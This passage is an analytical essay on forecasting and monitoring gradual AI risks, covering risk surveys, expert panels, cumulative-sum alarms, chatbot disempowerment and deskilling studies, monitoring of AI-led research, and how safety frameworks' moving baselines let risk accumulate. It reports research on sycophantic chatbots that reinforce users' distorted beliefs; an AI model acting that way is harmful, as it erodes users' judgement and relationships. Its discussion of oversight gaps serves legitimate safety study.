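### Fifth over ten years, thirtieth over two

The World Economic Forum takes a looser approach in its *Global Risks Report 2026*. It asks people in its network to rate the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten, and ranks the risks by their average scores. It collected the answers in August and September 2025. Of the 1,302 responses it used, 1,105 included severity ratings. About 38 percent of respondents worked in business and 24 percent in academia, and more than a third were in Europe. As a group, they are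 well connected but have no particular expertise in AI.

In the World Economic Forum's survey, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over a two-year horizon and fifth over ten years, the largest rise of any risk on the list. The Forum interprets the low short-term rank to mean that respondents see these harms as fairly distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as misinformation, which ranked second over two years. The survey can't show which explanation is right. A respondent worried about AI-generated propaganda could reasonably give a high score to misinformation, AI or both.

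The ten-year rank is also poor evidence that people expect gradual harm. Someone who fears a slow loss of jobs and someone who fears a sudden catastrophe in 2034 would both give AI a low score over two years and a high one over ten. The scale also doesn't separate probability from damage, so a person who thinks a disaster is unlikely and a person who thinks a modest harm is certain might both choose 4. The category includes any negative consequence of AI, intended or not, for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies.

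Small changes in the question can produce very different rankings. When respondents chose the single risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, AI came eighth, chosen by only 4 percent, or roughly 50 people. In a separate survey in the same report, more than 11,000 business leaders named the five risks most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country within two years, and AI came first in Germany and Kuwait.

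These rankings are useful for tracking what influential people worry about, because the World Economic Forum keeps the list of risks broadly consistent from year to year. They can also show that, as expected, respondents' concern depends heavily on the assessment window. But nobody will be able to check in 2036 whether a risk was correctly ranked fifth, and the report "does not offer predictions", according to its preface.

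### What the expert panel asks about gradual change

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project covers slow change more fully. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the general public. In an early round, experts expected workers to use generative AI in 18 percent of US work hours by 2030, up from a baseline of 4.1 percent. They also expected 15 percent of adults to use AI companions by 2030 and 30 percent by 2040.

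In April and May 2026, the panel asked whether AI would make people better or worse at various things over the next 20 years. The results are in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

- Solving problems: 73 percent of experts expected people to get better, compared with 49 percent of the public.
- Making difficult decisions: 58 percent of experts expected people to get better, compared with 37 percent of the public. Another 39 percent of the public expected them to get worse.
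- Forming meaningful relationships: 68 percent of experts and 67 percent of the public expected people to get worse, compared with 51 percent of superforecasters.

The question about decisions is close to a question about dependence, but the answers are hard to interpret. A respondent who expects people to decide better with an AI system and worse without one could answer either "better" or "worse". The percentages are also shares of respondents, so they don't show how large a change respondents expect.

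The institute's questions about concentrated power are less direct. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes questions about technology companies' future valuations and hiring. The answers are easy to check, but a company can double in value without gaining any control over a government. The 2026 questions on major risks also covered democratic backsliding in the world's ten largest economies. This is closer to political power, but a democracy can decline for reasons unrelated to AI. In the World Economic Forum's survey, "Concentration of strategic resources and technologies", which includes minerals as well as technologies, ranked 11th among risks over the next ten years.

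If no statistic exists, the panel can vote on the answer later. For instance, the institute would settle whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by asking whether more than half the panellists agree that it does, using a written definition. This lets people forecast vague subjects, but it is risky for gradual harm because panellists in 2040 may be so used to relying on AI that they no longer consider it dependence.

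Such questions are also easy to misreport. One asked what share of panellists would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. AIgazine, a news site, wrote that experts put "23% odds" on rapid progress. The institute had made the same mistake in *Introducing LEAP* and corrected it after readers complained. If every expert were certain that 23 percent of panellists would choose "rapid" and 77 percent would choose something slower, the average answer would be 23 percent, although nobody thought "rapid" had any chance of winning the vote.

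### Three ways to forecast dependence at work

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether hospital staff will become dangerously dependent on AI. It could ask forecasters for the value of an index of dependence at a future date, the date when the index will cross a threshold, or the probability of each step leading to harm.

The panel's question about work hours is an index question. The ministry could check the forecast every year, and nobody has to decide how much AI use is too much. But the index doesn't measure harm. A doctor who compares her own diagnosis with a model's may add as many AI-assisted hours as one who approves the model's diagnosis without reading it. If AI becomes a routine part of hospital software, staff may also stop noticing it, and could then report less use in a survey even as they became more dependent on it. A better index would be how accurately staff diagnose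 patients on days without AI, but somebody would have to start collecting that data.

Even good indices can miss what people care about. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports another round of the panel, in which the forecasts for rapid AI progress included a ten-year increase in life expectancy. An assessor who looked only at health and income would conclude that nothing was wrong.

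A threshold date is more useful for planning, because the ministry can count backwards from it to find its lead time. The ministry might ask when staff will first use AI in half of their working hours. The answer depends heavily on the shape of the trend. Suppose the share rises from 4.1 percent in 2025 to 18 percent in 2030, as in the panel's forecast for all workers. It will reach 50 percent around 2041 if it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points a year, or around 2033 if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Two forecasters who agree about 2030 could therefore disagree by eight years about the threshold date. The threshold is also arbitrary, since nothing special has to happen at 50 percent.

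Forecasts of this kind have recently underestimated AI progress. The panel estimated when a model would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. When the survey opened, the best model could manage tasks of 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had tested a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that length doubles every seven months, it will pass eight hours in about ten months, or early 2027. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too.

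A forecast has to allow for the possibility that a threshold is never crossed. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Together, these give only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the date alone makes the experts seem more confident than they were.

The ministry could also ask about a chain of steps. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) explains a conditional question with the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. For the hospitals, a chain with invented numbers might be:

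1. By 2035, staff use AI in half of their working hours: 60 percent.
2. If so, most of them can no longer do the work safely without it: 50 percent.
3. If both are true, a long AI outage causes many avoidable deaths by 2045: 20 percent.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 6 percent. Of the three approaches, only this one estimates the probability of an actual harm, and it shows where prevention might work. Regular practice without AI would reduce the second probability, and a backup supplier would reduce the third.

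However, adding ten percentage points to the probability of each step more than doubles the result, from 6 to 12.6 percent. Forecasters may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who pictures today's hospitals, where older doctors trained without AI, will underestimate the probability of the third step. The 6 percent covers only one path, so the total risk is higher if dependence can kill patients in other ways, such as through errors that nobody catches. If staff never reach the first threshold, nobody can score the forecasts for the other two.

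A conditional probability doesn't establish a cause. For example, understaffed hospitals might adopt AI fastest and cope worst with an outage. Banning AI there would not solve the staff shortage and might make it worse.

Cost used to be another obstacle to long chains. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters took weeks and thousands of dollars, whereas AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard where several AI models forecast catastrophic risks in near real time. A ministry could therefore afford to ask about each of forty steps every month. It is still unclear how well the models handle conditional questions, which Alexander lists as an open problem.

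The later steps in a chain of forecasts are usually the hardest to predict, because they depend on how institutions respond. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with a good record on AI earned it mostly by predicting technical progress, and have a worse record on politics, the economy and culture. For a slow-moving risk, the best approach is probably to ask index questions about the next few years and use a chain to work out which indices matter. The chain's final probability deserves much less trust than the individual steps.

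### The dates European developers must estimate

The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to forecast when their models will become more capable of causing certain harms. For each risk with defined tiers of model capability, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a company whose best model is in the second tier for cyber offence might forecast a 20 percent chance of reaching the third tier within six months and a 60 percent chance within 18 months. If the safeguards needed for the third tier take a year to build, the company should start building them now.

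This requirement suits rising cyber capability but does little for most slow social harms, because a developer that assessed dependence on AI without using tiers would not have to give a date. Similarly, OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, so it has no threshold to estimate a date for.

Developers know their own training plans better than any outside forecaster, but they have a stake in the forecast, since an early date may attract regulators or investors. The code allows companies to take account of combined forecasts and surveys produced with other developers, which would reduce the influence of any one company's bias, though not of a bias they all share. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. It also describes a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the EU's AI Office, which is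 meant to help companies apply the code consistently. The taskforce would be an obvious place to pool forecasts.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises the taskforce's July meeting, which covered how to learn about risks from the way people use released models, and when a developer may go further because a competitor has deployed an unsafe system. The summary doesn't mention pooled forecasts. To pool them properly, the companies would first have to agree on common tiers, since averaging dates makes no sense if they define the tiers differently.

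## How can a slow-moving risk be monitored?

Monitoring checks how far a forecast trend has progressed. Overseers can rely on reports after something goes wrong, or they can measure the same thing at regular intervals and look for a change. AI laws rely heavily on reports. California's SB 53, for example, gives large developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as an injury that results from a developer losing control of a model.

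Incident reports work well for sudden shocks because investigators can find out what happened on a particular day, and other companies can then fix the same fault. With gradual harm, there may be no particular day to report. If radiologists miss slightly more tumours each year because software now does most of the searching, each missed tumour looks like the ones radiologists have always missed.

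A trend is also hard to detect from a handful of reports. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models in mid-September. A day later, Anthropic announced that it had screened more than a billion decisions by its own AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. OpenAI's reports can explain what went wrong in six cases, but not whether such cases are becoming more common. Anthropic's rate can show that if the company keeps publishing it and the screening stays equally strict.

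### Why tests before release miss the effects of long use

Before releasing a model, a developer typically gives it prompts and checks the answers. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a case that such a test would miss. Someone repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions, the chatbot keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the user accepts, until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

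Li and colleagues call the underestimation of such harms "trajectory neglect". They offer the example as a possibility to investigate and don't assume that repeated use is bad for people, since good advice also changes what people believe and do. They argue that a claim about months of use needs evidence about that whole period, which a sample of answers in which no problems were found doesn't provide.

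Longer tests solve only part of the problem. A developer can have another AI system play the user for hundreds of turns and check whether the chatbot becomes more flattering over time. But this wouldn't show whether a real person would become lonelier, because the simulated user has no real relationships that could weaken.

Small effects are also very hard to detect after a single conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that each daily conversation lowers people's confidence in their own judgement by 0.1 points on a scale where scores typically differ from the average by about 10 points (the standard deviation). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of one conversation, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups. If the daily effects add up, the difference after 28 days would be 2.8 points, and 200 people in each group would be enough. Real effects may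 fade or level off, and researchers can only find that out by following people over time.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Anyone measuring a trend has to decide when a rise is more than chance. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when one month's figure is unusually high. This wastes information, because six slightly high months in a row may be stronger evidence than one very high month. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page devised a method that adds up the small excesses. Factories use it to detect when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment.

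The method keeps a running total, *S*, which starts at zero. Each month, the analyst calculates

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + *x*(*t*) − μ − *k*).

The steps are:

1. Take this month's figure, *x*(*t*), and subtract the baseline, μ (mu), which is the average from a period before the suspected rise.
2. Subtract an allowance, *k*, so that small excesses don't count.
3. Add the result to last month's total.
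4. If the new total is below zero, set it to zero, so that a run of good months can't hide a later rise.
5. Raise the alarm if the total is above a chosen limit, *h*.

Suppose a hospital regulator receives an average of 10 reports a month of staff accepting a wrong answer from an AI system, with a standard deviation of 3. The number then starts to rise by 0.5 a month. The regulator sets *k* at 1.5 and *h* at 15. The table leaves out random variation.

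| Month | Reports | Reports minus 11.5 (μ + *k*) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 13.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 13.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 14.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 14.5 | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 |
| 11 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 18.0 |

The alarm sounds in month 11. A simple alarm triggered by any single month with more than 19 reports, three standard deviations above the baseline, would not sound until month 19.

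The eight-month gap somewhat overstates the cumulative chart's advantage. Real figures vary from month to month, and one high month will often set off the simple alarm early. With a standard deviation of 3, the simple alarm is more likely than not to sound by month 13, while the cumulative chart typically sounds around month 10. That lead of about three months is still useful if a remedy takes a year.

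Any alarm will sometimes sound when nothing has changed. If the monthly figures follow a bell curve and don't influence one another, the cumulative alarm sounds falsely about once every 78 years, and the simple alarm about once every 62. If the regulator lowered the simple alarm's limit to 15 reports, it would sound in month 11, but it would also sound falsely about every 21 months. Lowering *h* from 15 to 12 makes the cumulative alarm sound one month earlier, in month 10, with a false alarm about once every 28 years.

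This trade-off is less favorable when the regulator watches more than one hospital. With 100 hospitals, each with its own chart, there would be a false alarm somewhere about every nine months at the higher limit and every three or four months at the lower one. False alarms would probably be more frequent in practice, because real reports come in bursts. A newspaper story about AI errors, for example, may prompt staff at every hospital to report things they would have ignored the month before.

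The baseline also has to stay fixed. If the regulator compares each month with the average of the previous three, the difference never exceeds 1 report. That is below the allowance of 1.5, so the alarm never goes off, however high the number rises. There can be good reasons to adjust a figure, such as when the number of staff using the system doubles. The regulator should account for this by counting reports per thousand users from the start, without changing the baseline.

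### What studies of chatbot use have found

The largest body of evidence on whether chatbots weaken people's judgement comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The ratings mostly concern "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, because a transcript usually can't show whether it did.

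About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regretting a message that Claude had written for them, appeared in 0.018 percent. The last two figures are probably too low, because people who later regret something seldom go back and tell the chatbot.

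These numbers depend on the rating model. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since the model could rate a conversation "moderate" when a person rated it "mild" and the test would still count this as agreement. Such differences could affect the study's trend, which counts only conversations rated moderate or severe.

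A single week can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The study therefore used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Signs of actual harm also rose that summer, then fell.

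Anthropic's release of two new models in May can't fully explain why the share rose, because the increase built up over several months. People may have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles. Or better models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so that fewer people left angry ratings about bad code and personal conversations made up a larger share of what remained. A shift toward riskier topics explains only part of the rise, because the rate also went up within those topics.

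Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential a thumbs up more often than average. A monitoring system that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of these conversations. But ratings were below average where users had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret, so some of the harm could be detected through complaints after it had happened.

The main limitation of a study of slow change is that it doesn't follow individuals over time. A hundred worrying conversations might come from a hundred people each having one bad evening or from one person in steady decline, and the two cases would need very different remedies.

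Following the same people over time is more work. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 participants for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voice modes, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

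According to Li and colleagues, the updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but Fang and colleagues didn't assign the amount of use at random, so the reason may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more. With about 330 people in each of the three text and voice groups, the trial could reliably detect differences of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, but it could have missed smaller ones. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one made people better or worse off.

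An earlier survey, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), found that heavier users of companion chatbots had fewer people in their social networks, but it too couldn't show which came first, because it surveyed them only once. It also found a group of "fulfilled" users with high levels of problematic use, so monitoring only loneliness could miss people who are content but dependent.

A newer experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect. Over three weeks, people interacted repeatedly with a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that flatters and agrees too readily. Li and colleagues report that this affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social contact. The title of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper says that human interaction came to feel "more effortful and less satisfying". This change could reinforce itself, since people who enjoy company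 less have more reason to return to the chatbot, but three weeks is too short to show whether it does.

Averages may hide a slow-moving harm that affects only some people. Li and colleagues cite research finding that social media use was associated with better mood in some adolescents, worse mood in others and little change in the rest. If a chatbot makes nine people in ten slightly less lonely and the tenth much lonelier, the average may barely change. Researchers can look at subgroups, but if they check enough of them, one will look alarming by chance, so they should name the groups they are worried about before they see the data.

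### Lost skill

Anthropic's study deliberately leaves out most loss of skill. It compares relying on a chatbot to using satellite navigation and losing the ability to steer by the stars, which it doesn't count as disempowerment. But a hospital or an air force that must keep working when the system fails needs to monitor lost skill.

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations that doctors carried out without the tool before and after it was introduced. Doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

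The study measured performance on days without AI, which is close to the ideal measure of dependence at work. The drop is large, and missing such growths can be fatal. But the study compared two periods and had no comparison group of clinics that never got the tool. The total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors could explain part of the drop. The tool was a specialised image detector, and general chatbots may affect skills differently.

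A randomised experiment in a Turkish high school had the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand students an ordinary chatbot for maths practice. These students solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without a chatbot, but scored 17 percent lower than them in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the loss. The experiment concerns skills that students never learned, not skills that experts forgot, but it shows that performance with AI can rise while performance without it falls, so monitoring only results with AI can miss the harm.

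### A disputed trend: young workers

Jobs are much easier to monitor than judgement because employers keep payroll records, but economists disagree about how to interpret those records. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the usual method, in which researchers estimate each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work AI could do or already does, and then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations.

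The most prominent study, Stanford's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), found no sign of economy-wide job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, uses payroll data covering millions of American workers through June 2026.

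Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young people fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is the 19 percent gap. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young people lost their jobs. The gap also seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and much less from people leaving or losing jobs.

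There are good reasons to suspect that AI contributed to the declines in employment. They are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, and part of the divergence began before most people used generative AI. It is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. The researchers call the patterns descriptive and say they can't establish how much of the decline AI caused.

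Results from other countries are mixed. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is suspiciously early, since ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

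Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026 in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This points to a broader cause, such as a weak economy, but AI could still have reduced hiring a bit more in some occupations. It is therefore important to measure whether the exposed occupations did worse than the rest, as the American and French studies do.

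A cumulative-sum chart would probably have raised an alarm on the American data already, but it would not settle this dispute, because everyone could agree that the gap was real and still disagree about the cause. Whether the cause matters depends on the remedy. Extra help for young people looking for work would be useful whatever the cause, but a tax on AI would do little if the gap came from interest rates or education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now plan to update their main results every month, which should at least show whether the gap is growing, even if explaining it takes years.

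### A leading indicator: research led by AI

Employment figures tend to change only once people are missing out on jobs. A leading indicator is more useful for prevention because it tends to change before the harm occurs. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing one such indicator, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. The worry is that AI progress could become too fast for people to oversee, which is also the worry about the self-improvement that OpenAI tracks.

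Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the difference between work in which AI collaborates with people and work that it leads, where it makes more of the important decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from 1 percent in March, according to Reuters. It collaborated on more than 90 percent and didn't operate fully autonomously in any of the work measured.

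The rapid rise is a reason to measure the indicator often. An annual review in March would have found almost nothing, and the next one would have come a year later. The measure also worked as a leading indicator, because it rose while people were still supervising the work and could change how they did it.

However, the 26 percent is an estimate based on ratings from Anthropic's own models. If a new model gives the same work higher ratings than its predecessor did, the share will rise even if nobody is working differently. Anthropic could check for this by having each new model rate the same sample of past work.

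The share also doesn't measure how fast research is going. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or smaller if people spend their time checking its results.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's attempt to measure the speed directly. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.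 So there is decent evidence that research has sped up, but much less agreement about how much.

Easier ways of measuring the speed have not worked well. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public benchmarks are no substitute, because they measure what a model can do and not how much it speeds up the company's work. Benchmarks also stop registering improvement once scores get close to the maximum. On one test of whether models could reproduce published research, scores went from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

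### What is missing

Good comparison groups are the hardest thing to get. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, and those who don't are increasingly unusual, so differences between the two groups could reflect the kind of people who avoid chatbots as much as the effects of using them. Companies could solve much of this problem by giving each new feature, such as long-term memory, to a random half of willing users six months before the rest, and measuring loneliness, reliance and independent judgement in both groups. Li and colleagues suggest similar comparisons, in which researchers vary one response policy or memory setting and keep the rest similar. Software companies already run such experiments to find out which design keeps people coming back.

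Outsiders also need access to company data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that, to avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, and METR could publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

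For data about users, privacy is as much an obstacle as secrecy. Tracking whether a user is becoming dependent means keeping a long record of their most personal conversations, and Li and colleagues warn that this kind of safety system could turn into surveillance. One compromise is for companies to run an agreed analysis themselves and publish only the totals. *Who's in Charge?* makes its rating instructions public, so OpenAI or Google could apply them to their own users' conversations. The results wouldn't be perfectly comparable between companies, because their chatbots have different users, but each company could track its own trend.

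Measuring a risk helps only if someone has agreed to act on the result. Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). People can argue for months about whether an acceleration is "dramatic". A numerical threshold would help, but it would not be enough. If it were set at twice the earlier pace, for example, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would include values on both sides of it. The policy would also have to specify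 which estimation method counts and what happens when the result is unclear.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more definite rule in November 2026. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. No company would pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic. He published the company's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but pointed out drawbacks to using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a company could make a model much more capable without getting closer to the limit. The companies have not yet agreed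 on any limits.

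## How can risk grow without any single assessment registering it?

A developer can measure every model's risk accurately and still miss a cumulative rise if it compares each model only with the one before. Suppose it allows each release to be at most 3 percent riskier than its predecessor. If twenty releases in a row use the full allowance, every one passes, but the risk ends up at 1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81 times the original.

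The problem here is that the baseline, the level of risk against which the developer compares a new model, rises with each release. If the developer had compared every model with the original and allowed a total increase of 10 percent, the fourth release would have failed.

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | 9% |
| 4 | 3% | 13% |
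| 10 | 3% | 34% |
| 20 | 3% | 81% |

Measurement error makes a moving baseline worse. If the developer's tests are accurate only to within 5 percent, a 3 percent rise looks like no rise, and the company could honestly report twenty times that nothing had changed. A single comparison of the first and last models would reveal the increase, as long as somebody had kept the first model and could run the same tests on it. (A cumulative-sum chart needs a fixed baseline for the same reason.)

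The 3 percent figure is invented. Real rules use words such as "meaningful", "material" and "minor", which make small steps even harder to add up.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

A company's baseline can also move because of somebody else's model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and other developers' models already create. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI added a clause for the case where another developer produces a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, on three conditions:

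- OpenAI assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, and that safety experts disagreed about the revised framework. Fortune's description makes the release condition sound looser than it is, since OpenAI would still need stronger safeguards than the rival's.

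Under the third condition, the least careful developer determines how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60 percent, OpenAI could go down to 65 percent and still meet the condition. If another company then released a similar model whose safeguards stopped only 30 percent, OpenAI could go down to 35 percent. However, two companies that both followed this rule couldn't keep pushing each other down, because each would have to stay above the other, so every further drop requires a developer that doesn't follow the rule.

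The first condition should prevent a fall that large, but this depends on the level of risk OpenAI measures from. According to the clause, the rival's action could raise "the baseline risk". If OpenAI measures from this higher level, each adjustment can look harmless even though total risk has risen a lot. OpenAI is also not required to restore its old safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

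OpenAI also considers competitors at a less noticeable step, when its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework's three conditions don't apply to this step.

### Can comparisons chain under the European code?

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a developer do less work on a "similarly safe or safer model", for example by not bringing in independent evaluators. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* called this clause "pretty broad ranging" and said it is one of the clauses that keep the code focused on the frontier.

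To use the clause for a particular risk, a developer compares its new model with a "safe reference model". The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and the new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities. The developer must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk. But it may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially increase the risk, which could start a chain of small increases.

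Suppose model A has had a full assessment. Model B is slightly more capable and qualifies by comparison with A. Can the developer then compare model C with B, and model D with C?

Appendix 2 of the code doesn't expressly forbid this, but its conditions for a reference model probably do. A reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025 or have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A developer could argue that B completed the process because the code excused it from the missing parts. But if A stops qualifying as a reference model, the appendix gives the developer six months to find another one or to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process for B. This implies that B hasn't completed the full process, so the better reading is that C has to be compared with A.

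Comparing each new model with the first one, model A, limits how much risk can build up unnoticed. If each model is 3 percent riskier than the one before it, the developer has to defend an increase of about 6 percent for model C, the third model, and about 30 percent for the tenth. At some point it can no longer call the increase minor.

Risk can still rise even when models go through full assessments. If C passes one, it becomes a new reference model, although it is riskier than A. In a full assessment, the developer judges C against criteria it wrote for acceptable risk, and these limit the total rise as long as they stay the same. The developer can revise the criteria, but it has to record each revision in a changelog and give the EU's AI Office the new version.

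Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. This exception matters less each year for the most capable new models, which score far above any model from that time. It could still help a developer releasing a smaller model.

The code's security rules contain one explicitly moving baseline. A developer need not apply the code's protections against theft to a model if a more capable one is publicly available for download. This exemption is reasonable in itself, because a thief would gain little. But the capability level below which models are exempt rises whenever someone publishes a stronger model, whether or not anyone has found that model safe.

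### Fixed comparison years

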